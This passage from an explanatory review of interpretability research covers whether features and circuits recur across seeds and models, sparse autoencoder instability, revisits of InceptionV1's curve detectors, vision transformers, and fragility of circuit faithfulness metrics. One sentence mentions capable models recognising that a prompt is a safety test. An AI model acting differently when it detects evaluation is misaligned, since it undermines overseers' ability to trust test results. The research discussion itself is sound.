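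Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy, and simple classifiers could recover similar linguistic information from their activations. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both were runs of 410-million-parameter models whose training loss spiked suddenly. But the models often got different questions right. By the end of training, agreement between their answers to two sets of science questions was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

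Measures of gender bias varied a lot with the seed. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this mostly reflects unreliable tests. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tested a single run could easily draw the wrong conclusion. These results concern the models' answers and general properties of their activations, so they can't show whether models with similar scores also have similar circuits.

### Comparing features instead of neurons

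Because a single neuron can have several meanings, researchers can instead use sparse autoencoders to extract features from two models and compare those. Bricken and colleagues did this with two one-layer transformers trained from different random seeds. Most features from one model had a similar feature in the other, and the two sets of features were more alike than either was to its own model's neurons. This is consistent with the idea that networks share features but spread them over neurons in different ways.

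Later studies compare models that differ in more than their seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) matches features by how strongly their activations correlate, and reports significant similarity between different language models' feature spaces. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares transformers with Mamba, a design that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. It reports that the two designs share mostly similar features, and that their induction circuits have a similar structure, with some differences.

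Finding a transformer's circuit in a network without attention heads is better evidence for a shared algorithm than finding it in another transformer. But any claim that networks share most of their features depends partly on how reliably autoencoders find those features.

### When the instrument varies

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Two autoencoders for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had more features, 30% were shared.

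Using more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features, but with nine for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, so a single dictionary seems to miss interpretable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses.

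The figures depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. Most of these autoencoders were TopK, which means they keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations and set the rest to zero. Older ReLU autoencoders share much more of their features across seeds, and earlier studies using them on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a less worrying result when they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features in a dictionary were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable features contributed most to the autoencoder's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features had little effect on either, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them.

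The unstable features lie mostly within a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that is nearly the same in every dictionary. Within a plane, for example, many different pairs of directions can describe every point, so two autoencoders could learn different directions and still capture the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds consistently recovered the other 80, but not those 20. This shows that shared planes can produce unstable features, but not that they explain all the unstable features in GPT-2.

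With more training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that the seed and the details of training will affect autoencoders' agreement on single directions more than their agreement on the spaces those directions span.

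A low match between dictionaries from two models is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two dictionaries from the same model match. Suppose that dictionaries from two models share 40% of their features. If two dictionaries from the same model also share only 40%, the models may be as similar as the method can detect. If dictionaries from the same model share 90%, the models probably differ.

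A high match is more convincing, because the models' features had to be similar enough to match despite the noise, but it can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Another team had used them to match features between neighbouring layers, and some of that agreement may come from the shared seed. A feature with a good explanation also may not reappear. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, few features were stable, although many still scored well on automatic tests of their explanations.

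Circuit-finding methods have a similar problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) searched for a circuit for one task in one model while varying reasonable choices, such as how to disable components and where to set the size threshold. The resulting circuits agreed more than random circuits of the same size did, but they still differed a great deal, and their behavior was almost uncorrelated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by contrast, argues that search methods find structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. Both papers suggest that searches of the same model can return different lists of components, so different lists from two models are weak evidence that the models work differently.

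### How strong is the agreement at each level?

The evidence is strongest for common low-level features. Curve detectors recur in several vision models, and the GPT-2 copies share neurons for letters, words and positions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that the shared neurons in the first layer have an especially large effect on predictions. But simple features don't always recur. Many of the unstable autoencoder features respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and they tend to fire rarely. Features that fire often and are useful seem the most likely to recur.

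Agreement between individual neurons is weak, at 1% to 5% even under favourable conditions. A model's overall organisation is more consistent. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of a small language model during training and finds "an astonishing degree of universality" in its large-scale structure across four seeds. However, one part developed differently in two of the seeds, and the researchers examined only one seed closely.

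Separately trained networks learn moderately similar algorithms, though how similar they look depends on how abstractly researchers describe them. Networks that do modular addition look alike when described as versions of the remainder method, but less alike when described as using the "clock" or "pizza" algorithm. Induction appears in both transformers and Mamba, and the broad steps of the indirect object circuit recur across sizes of Pythia. However, *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) found clear differences between models trained with different seeds. It trained models to handle conflicting information in their context, with three seeds for each of 25 settings, then intervened on them to measure which way their mechanism leaned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result varied by more than 0.3 between seeds in 13 settings, and the direction differed between seeds in eight. Repeating a run with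 the same seed gave identical training, so the differences came from the seed.

There is little reason to expect the exact components to match. *Position* (2026) cites work by Rivière and Trott on the attention heads that help a model distinguish the senses of a word. The layers containing the most important of these heads varied with the random seed used in training. The paper adds that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it exists in a copy trained from another seed.

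## What did researchers find when they returned to vision models?

The exact InceptionV1 network that the Circuits team studied is still public, so anyone can check what the team wrote about it without differences between seeds affecting the comparison. Since 2024, a few researchers have done so with sparse autoencoders and related methods. Their results show how well the original descriptions have held up, and whether years of knowledge about one network help the next person who studies it.

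### New features in the gaps

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, which the Circuits team had catalogued in 2020. The fifth layer's curve detectors were a natural test because researchers knew more about them than about any other neurons in the network.

The ten original detectors left gaps in the circle of orientations. Gorton used drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the Circuits team had done, and recorded how strongly the autoencoder's features responded. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps.

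The autoencoder had no information about which neurons the team had picked out, so the match is good independent support for the original ten. But the original account was incomplete, because InceptionV1 also represents the missing orientations, using combinations of neurons that a researcher looking at one neuron at a time would miss.

The Circuits team had noticed that some neurons respond to curves in two very different orientations, and suspected that these neurons were polysemantic. Gorton found that one of them, 3b:359, splits mainly into three features. Two respond to a single curve each, and the third still responds to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single features rose. This supports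 Gorton's suspicion, but the result also depends on a setting the researcher chooses, and nobody knows which setting is right.

Autoencoders also helped explain neurons that the 2020 catalogue could not classify. One neuron in the second layer contributes to several features, including brightness gradients in various directions and contrasts between colours. Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and gave examples rather than a count, so the paper doesn't show what share of the unexplained neurons could be broken down into features in this way.

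During these checks, Gorton also found an error in the copy of InceptionV1 included in Lucent, a popular library for making feature visualizations. Converting the network to a newer programming framework had slightly changed a normalisation step, which significantly altered the network's behaviour. Gorton compared the copy with the original and corrected it. Researchers can build on each other's findings about InceptionV1 only if they all study the same network, and some Lucent users had been studying a slightly different one.

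### Do features stay in one branch?

From its fourth layer on, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches that use weight grids of different sizes, then joins their outputs. In 2021, Chelsea Voss and colleagues reported in the Circuits thread that the curve detectors are grouped in the branch with 5 by 5 grids. They called this pattern branch specialization.

To save computation, Gorton first trained the fifth-layer autoencoder on the 5 by 5 branch alone, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose grid size suited it best. A later autoencoder, trained on the whole layer, showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve detectors, the best-studied family of neurons, were among the most concentrated, as Voss's team had reported, but this observation did not generalise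 well to the rest of the layer.

The next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, have many more polysemantic neurons, which had limited the original team's study of circuits there. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on each of these layers. Voss and colleagues had guessed that the 5 by 5 branch of mixed4a specialises in complex geometric shapes, and the new features were consistent with this. In mixed4b, this branch's features mostly responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they responded more to particular species and breeds.

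Bozoukov also traced a small circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals feed a single feature for animal faces, which in turn feeds features for dogs' legs and fluffy white fur. The circuit resembles the dog-head circuit from 2020.

The evidence that these features are specialised is weaker than it looks. Bozoukov says the animal-face feature has around 40% of its norm, or length, in the 5 by 5 branch, but doesn't say what percentage to expect by chance. This branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons in the network's published design, so a random direction would have about an eighth of its squared length there, or about 35% of its length (the square root of one eighth is 0.35). If the 40% refers to length, the animal-face feature is barely more specialised than a random direction. Animal features in the next layer mostly reach 40% to 60%, which is somewhat better evidence.

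Gorton and Bozoukov each worked as sole author, one at a small company and the other at a community college. They could do so because the network, its training images and the earlier catalogue were all public.

### Ten detectors or one curve?

Nick Cammarata, who led the original curve study, returned to the subject in June 2026 as a co-author of *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire with Thomas Fel as first author. The paper argues that the curve detectors and Gorton's features are both fragments of a single continuous structure, and that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would be expected to break up such a structure.

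If a network stores a curve's orientation θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), describing that point exactly takes two numbers. An autoencoder that must keep few features active can describe it almost as well with one active feature, provided it has a separate direction for each narrow range of orientations. A tight limit on the number of active features therefore favours many narrow features, even if the network treats orientation as one continuous quantity.

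The block-sparse featurizer, Fel and colleagues' alternative, groups the dictionary's directions into blocks:

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

Here D_g is a block of b directions and z_g is a vector of b numbers. The method keeps only the few blocks where z_g is longest, but lets the numbers within each chosen block vary freely. The length of z_g shows how strongly a concept is present, and the individual numbers show which version of it. When b is 1, the method is close to an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

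The researchers first tried the method on artificial data made from known circles, spheres and other shapes. Single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for the ordinary autoencoder. This shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, since the data were sums of the kind of structure it is designed to find.

In InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves of every orientation. The researchers had given it 16 directions, far more than are needed to represent a circle, to see how many it would use. They then rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees and split the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic varies as cos θ and sin θ, the second as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on. As a control, they fed the block an input with only the first harmonic plus random noise.

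| Harmonic | Repeats every | Share of variance in the block | In the network's raw response | In the noise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 58.9% | 43.6% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 180° | 18.3% | 25.9% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 120° | 12.0% | 16.8% | 0.04% |

In 2020, Olah and colleagues noticed that most curve detectors respond to one orientation in the full circle, but the responses of some families repeat after 180 degrees. The second harmonic could explain this repetition. Curves at 30 and 210 degrees give opposite values of cos θ, 0.87 and −0.87, but the same value of cos 2θ, 0.5, so a neuron that depends only on the second harmonic responds the same way to both. *Structuring Sparsity* concludes that the 180-degree families read from this harmonic.

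The control rules out noise as the source of the higher harmonics, but any neuron that responds to only part of the circle will produce them. If a neuron's activation follows cos θ where that is positive and is zero elsewhere, about 84% of its variance is in the first harmonic and 15% is in the second. A more narrowly tuned neuron has more of its variance in the third and higher harmonics. An evenly spaced ring of such neurons has the same proportions as each neuron in it. Ten separate detectors could therefore produce a pattern much like the one in the table, and the harmonics may be only a summary of what the detectors do.

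The 180-degree families are better evidence that the second harmonic matters to the network, because a neuron that responds equally to opposite orientations doesn't use the first harmonic. But this explanation partly restates the observation. A stronger test would change the block's value from one orientation to another and check whether later layers respond accordingly. The researchers intervened this way on an image generator, but their analysis of InceptionV1 was purely statistical.

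The new account is also consistent with most of the old one. The network does have ten separate neurons, connected by the weights that the Circuits team read. The team had also described equivariance, the symmetry that makes a continuous account possible, but it had no way to treat the family as one object. Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can test Fel and colleagues' prediction that deeper layers will contain a richer structure that combines a curve's shape with its position on an object, as the brain's visual area V4 does.

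They started with InceptionV1 because researchers already knew much of what a method should find there. That knowledge is probably the most useful result of the months spent on ten neurons, because a new method that failed to find curve detectors would be suspect. Researchers don't understand any family of features in a language model as thoroughly.

### Vision research outside the Circuits thread

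Other groups had kept studying vision models. Many had earlier used attribution methods, which score how much each pixel contributes to a classification. Critics then found that some of these methods produced much the same image after the network's weights were randomised, so those methods' scores could not explain what the network had learned.

According to *Structuring Sparsity*, this led researchers to look for concepts instead, beginning with work by Been Kim and colleagues in 2018. Later methods, such as ACE in 2019 and CRAFT in 2023, found concepts by breaking activations into a smaller set of recurring parts. Researchers eventually recognised these methods as forms of dictionary learning, which also includes sparse autoencoders. Vision researchers had therefore been using similar methods for several years before Bricken's team published its dictionary for a one-layer language model.

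Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether progress in computer vision had made models easier to understand. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People should find this easy if the unit responds to something recognisable. Across nine models, neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. None of the newer models had more interpretable units than InceptionV1, and some of the most recent appeared to have less interpretable ones.

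This is evidence against Olah's 2021 suggestion that features become "crisper" as models improve, at least for individual units in vision models. It also suggests that InceptionV1 was unusually easy to study neuron by neuron, and that the Circuits team might have made less progress with a newer network. Newer models' features may still be as orderly, because a network could store clean features as directions spread over many neurons and still score poorly on this test.

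### Prisma and the move to vision transformers

Many newer vision models are transformers, so methods for language models should be easier to apply to them than to InceptionV1. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, March 2024) introduced Prisma, a library that does for vision transformers what TransformerLens does for language models.

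A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. An extra "class" token collects information from the patches, and the last layer turns it into scores for the possible categories. Two differences from language models matter for interpretability. Every patch can attend to every other, so no patch comes earlier or later, and researchers would need a new definition of an induction head to look for one. Image patches also have no fixed vocabulary. A yellow patch from an image of a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird", and nobody can say which label is right.

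Joseph tried a version of the logit lens that applies the final classification step to each patch instead of only the class token. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, it labelled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's as toilet, although the model had been trained only to label whole images. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had recently found something similar in CLIP, along with attention heads that specialise in colours, shapes or locations. Joseph also found that activation patching on one head in the last layer could switch the model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie.

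These were demonstrations on single images. When a reader remarked that the logit lens worked badly in earlier layers, the reply was that those readings might be misleading because different layers may represent information in different directions.

### Should researchers have waited?

The announcement called work beyond language "crucial" for safety, since advanced AI systems would also handle images. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, objected to that word. The commenter thought studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way to diversify, but argued that it wasn't crucial because mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared the claim to insisting that fusion power plants must also be studied outside the United States, when nobody has yet shown that fusion power works. The commenter thought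 researchers should first prove that the methods can solve a real problem, and saw little reason to expect methods that worked for language to fail for vision. Joseph mostly agreed with the commenter.

Another commenter argued that some general lessons might be easier to learn from images. Image generators are much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things, so there is less to explain, and toy models are closer to useful ones. Researchers can also more easily create inputs for which they know the ideal output. For example, an image autoencoder should return the picture it received, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word in a sentence.

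The same commenter worried that language gives researchers too many ready-made concepts. Wang's team could look for a circuit for indirect objects because grammarians had already named them. A model may also rely on useful categories that have no name, and researchers who look only for familiar ones will miss these or dismiss them as uninterpretable. People have fewer words for what they see in pictures, so researchers studying image models would have to deal with unnamed concepts sooner.

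These two positions are compatible, because the first concerns what the field most needed to prove and the second concerns where it might learn fastest. Participants also disagreed about how much interpretability had achieved in language models. A third participant said it had explained in-context learning, which had once been a mystery. The first commenter doubted this, and another said that even induction heads were still confusing. Yin and Steinhardt later found that other heads matter more for learning from examples, which suggests that both were right to be cautious.

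Interest in other kinds of model extended beyond one project. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* was written later in 2024 for people close to Meta's AI research laboratory. It describes its author as "pretty bearish" on putting language models first and says the laboratory took the same view.

### What newer vision models added

The first commenter's expectation that methods would carry over has proved partly right. By 2025, the Prisma toolkit supported more than 75 vision and video transformers and offered over 80 trained sparse autoencoders. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Prisma* that good autoencoders for vision can need many more active features at once than those for language. In some cases, replacing a vision model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction improved the model's predictions, whereas the same replacement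 always made predictions worse in Bricken's language model. The reconstruction may remove noise that was hurting the vision model. If so, a low loss is weak evidence that an autoencoder has captured everything the model represents.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) used an adapter to pass a vision transformer's output into a language model, then examined which of the language model's features became active. The visual information enters at the start, where word embeddings normally go, but it matched the language model's features best in the middle and late layers. Visual information therefore seems to fit a language model's more abstract features better than its early ones, which deal with individual tokens.

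There is also some support for the second commenter's point about known answers. Fel and colleagues applied their block method to DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. They rendered twelve three-dimensional objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them, so they knew exactly how much light fell on each object. One block tracked the amount of light and another the amount of shadow, and both responded to all twelve objects. The researchers had searched for blocks that followed the lighting in these same images, so a test on new objects would have been more convincing. Still, it is hard to imagine an equally exact check for most features of a language model.

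Researchers also found concepts that were hard to name. In SDXL, an image generator, they found blocks for hats, men and coffee. For each block, they fitted a grid to the values it takes and had the model draw one picture for each grid point. Pictures from the same region of a grid looked alike, but the grid's axes did not correspond to properties a person could interpret.

It is less clear whether these lessons will transfer back to language, as the second commenter hoped. In a related result, Gerasimov and colleagues found that different autoencoders trained on GPT-2 learned different individual directions, but that those directions spanned the same space. But Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would work poorly if applied directly to language or video, because features there may depend on order and time in ways their method doesn't account for.

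## Is depth on one model worth the risk of conclusions that hold only there?

Researchers who spend months on one network, such as InceptionV1 or GPT-2 small, are betting that they will learn something that applies to other networks, or at least build something others can use.

### What researchers gain from sharing a network

Shared tools save a lot of work. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with several alternatives in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained no autoencoders themselves because the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries were already public.

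Sharing a network also helps people catch each other's mistakes. Gorton could correct a faulty copy of InceptionV1 by comparing it with the original. GPT-2 XL and GPT-4's descriptions of its neurons were both public, so Huang's team could show that many of the descriptions were unreliable.

A well-studied network also lets researchers test new methods against known results. A circuit-finding method always returns some circuit, and in an unfamiliar model nobody can tell whether it is the right one. In GPT-2 small, a method that misses the name mover heads has probably failed. Researchers can test feature-extraction methods the same way, by checking whether they find the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

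### Heads that serve two tasks

A common criticism of circuit research is that each circuit explains only one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe a worst case in which a model handles every task differently, so a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

They tested this by comparing the indirect object task with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt gives one worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the pencil's colour. The two tasks have little grammar in common, but both require the model to copy one of several earlier words. GPT-2 small did badly on the coloured objects, so the team used GPT-2 medium, where they first traced the indirect object circuit again and found all its parts.

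The team then took the 2% of heads that mattered most for each task. This gave 32 heads, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both circuits. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use mover heads to copy the answer. They differ in the middle, where the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads in place of the inhibition heads. The content gatherers pass on which object the question is about, which steers the movers towards the right colour, whereas the inhibition heads steer them away from a wrong word.

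GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three colours listed. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues guessed that these heads would help if they attended only to the wrong colours, as they attend to the wrong name in the other task. They forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to do this, and accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes.

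The gain is less remarkable than it looks because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the heads attend to the wrong ones. The negative mover head simply lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, which is more informative because those heads work mainly through other heads. The mover heads also responded as expected from the indirect object circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

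Other pairs of tasks had much less in common. A circuit for completing a range of years shared only four of its 18 components with the coloured-objects circuit and three with the indirect object circuit. In larger models, Merullo and colleagues made only a preliminary comparison of the coloured-objects and indirect object tasks, looking at the ten heads with the most direct effect on each answer. GPT-2 large used five of the same heads for both tasks. GPT-2 XL used none of the same heads, although several of its heads behaved the same way in both tasks. So this evidence that findings carry over between tasks comes mostly from one network, and the overlap in specific heads shrank as the models grew.

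### Quirks of GPT-2

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the residual stream. Many later models, including Pythia and Llama, instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A mechanism that reads positions from the residual stream might therefore exist in GPT-2 but not in these models. There is some reason to suspect this, because GPT-2 seems to have the Q-composition version of the induction head, which needs position information in the residual stream, and its indirect object circuit passes along the position of the repeated name.

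But Tigges's team also found the main steps of the indirect object circuit in Pythia, so the algorithm doesn't require GPT-2's position vectors. Those vectors may still affect how GPT-2 carries it out.

The negative mover heads are a clearer example of a quirk. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the correct name, and Wang's team suggested that this avoids large losses by making the model less confident. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative mover head attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead, which helps the model choose the correct one. This head had a larger direct effect on the answer than any other.

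Merullo and colleagues suggest that scale may explain the difference. But Pythia-160M, which is hardly larger than GPT-2 small, also has heads that lower the logit of the repeated name. GPT-2 small, the best-studied of these models, seems to be the exception here, and researchers couldn't have discovered that by studying it alone.

### A neuron that seemed to change its meaning

Conclusions can also depend on which text researchers use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. With questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With passages from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date. With sentences from novels, it seemed to respond to people taking things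 from a pocket or briefcase.

To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or direction, or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

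Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one collection to the next. The annotators' readiness to see patterns probably also contributed.

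This is a serious problem for anyone who interprets neurons from their strongest examples, but studying more networks would not solve it, because a researcher could make the same mistake with ten models and one collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which is much easier than starting again with a new model.

They also found some directions that hold across collections. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-token pairs. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in a single collection and almost never in all four.

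Conclusions about the indirect object circuit carry a similar risk, because Wang's team studied it in sentences from only 15 templates. The coloured-objects experiment is a partial check, since many of the same heads had similar functions on very different text.

### Scores that depend on how researchers remove the rest

Wang's team reported that their circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such a number depends on the method used to measure it. They list six choices researchers make when disabling everything outside a circuit. For example, researchers can replace a head's whole output or only its connections to certain other parts, and the replacement can be zeros, an average or the output from another sentence. No two of the seven earlier studies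 they reviewed had made the same choices.

Wang's team described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. Other combinations of testing choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

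The circuit's score even depends on whether logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's team averaged first, which gives lower scores on the real data. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, so the circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many sentences.

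Miller and colleagues then examined tiny transformers that a compiler had built from a program, so the correct circuit was known. One of them calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing and the connection seems unnecessary. But setting the signal to zero removes that information, which makes the connection seem essential.

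Both results are correct, because they answer different questions. An earlier study tested three search algorithms that swap in signals from other inputs, but it judged them against the circuit that includes such connections, so they seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms with the circuit that fits the swapping method, all three recovered it perfectly.

Researchers may also develop methods that work mainly on the most famous circuit. Partly for this reason, Mueller and colleagues included two tasks that interpretability researchers had rarely studied. Their results also show that success on GPT-2 small is a poor guide to success elsewhere. They measured the average gap between a circuit and the full model over many circuit sizes, where 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.7. On the indirect object task, testing every connection by experiment gave the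 best result in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. A faster method that estimates the effects from gradients scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5. The slower method may have done worse in Qwen-2.5 partly because its slowness limited the team to fewer examples.

None of this shows that the indirect object circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure exactly, consider which task they are testing, and report the worst cases as well as the average. Such criticism is easier when many people know the same circuit. Makelov and colleagues separately warned that methods that intervene on chosen directions in a model's activations can produce illusory explanations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even good explanations can count as illusions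 under Makelov's definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the method. They still thought the examples had advanced the field.

### Models that can't do the task

GPT-2 small is too weak for many questions that researchers now want to ask. Mueller and colleagues had each model write its own answers, without worked examples:

| Model | Indirect object | Simple multiple choice | Addition | Easy science questions |
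|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 93% |

GPT-2 small beats Llama on the indirect object task but fails at everything else, so the task that made it famous is a poor measure of its general ability. Even in-depth study of GPT-2 small cannot explain how a model does addition.

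One reply is that researchers can apply the same approach to a different model. Merullo's team moved to GPT-2 medium when the smaller model could not do the second task, and used what they knew about the smaller model to decide which heads to adjust. This works when the larger model uses a mechanism that the smaller one has. It doesn't help with behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, such as recognising that a prompt is a safety test.

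### Flies, mice and networks

Biologists have argued over similar questions for decades. The physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that many problems can be studied most conveniently in some particular animal. In *What's So Special About Model Organisms?* (2011), the philosophers Ankeny and Leonelli discuss this principle but ask more of a model organism than convenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms*, they think it should have a broad scope, so that results extend to many other species, and a clear target, meaning the phenomena it is used to study.

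*Model organisms*, by Prieto and Fabregas Tejeda, says the biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes two kinds of model organism. Exemplary models represent the larger group they belong to, while surrogates stand in for humans in medical research. In a review of Ankeny and Leonelli's book, Bolker objects that results from laboratory organisms may not apply to humans, because the organisms vary little and live in controlled conditions, while humans vary a great deal and respond to their surroundings.

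GPT-2 small is a surrogate in this sense when researchers use it to learn about the models that companies now deploy. Bolker's objection applies too, because most of what they know about GPT-2 small comes from one set of weights and a narrow range of prompts.

Other philosophers regard model organisms mainly as tools for developing techniques and knowledge that scientists can use elsewhere. This seems the better defence of studying one network in depth. InceptionV1 has been useful for testing feature-extraction methods whether or not it resembles a modern model. But the techniques also have to transfer, and the gap between GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 shows that they may not.

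The comparison with biology is also weaker because two networks trained from different seeds have no common ancestor. Yeast and humans share ancestors, which is a good reason to expect that they share basic machinery. By studying yeast, biologists worked out much of how cells digest their own parts, and the process turned out to be similar in humans. Any similarity between two networks has to come from their data, design and training, and researchers have measured only partial agreement.

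In other ways, networks are easier to study than organisms. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and argues that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. Researchers can also copy a network exactly and repeat any experiment on it.

### Testing several models or many seeds

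A benchmark such as *MIB* reduces the risk of depending on one model. Besides testing methods for finding circuits, it tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. For example, a person calculating 17 + 25 adds 7 and 5 and carries a one. A researcher who thinks that some part of a model's activations represents the carried digit can replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the researcher is right, the model should then answer 32 instead of 42.

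The most successful method overall was distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples where the researcher specifies the quantity. For the carried digit in Llama, it produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on average and 65% in the best layer. This suggests that either the hypothesis about carrying is only partly right or the method finds only part of what the model stores.

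Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. On easy science questions, the team tried to change which position in the answer list a model took to be correct. Using the features worked 55% of the time in Llama and 54% in Gemma, while using the neurons worked 69% and 63% of the time. Because the result appears in both models, it is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that can learn non-linear features did substantially better in a later competition based on the benchmark.

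But a benchmark compares methods and doesn't explain how a model works. It also needs someone to propose what the model might be computing. For the indirect object task, Mueller's team tested only the heads that Wang's team had already identified in GPT-2 small, so even this broad comparison depended on an earlier deep study.

Another option is to train many networks and study how they vary. PolyPythias does this for language models, and *Model Zoos* (2022) provides populations of networks for studying what their weights have in common. Such collections can show whether a finding is typical, but they can't easily replace detailed study, because tracing a circuit by hand in every network multiplies the work.

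### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

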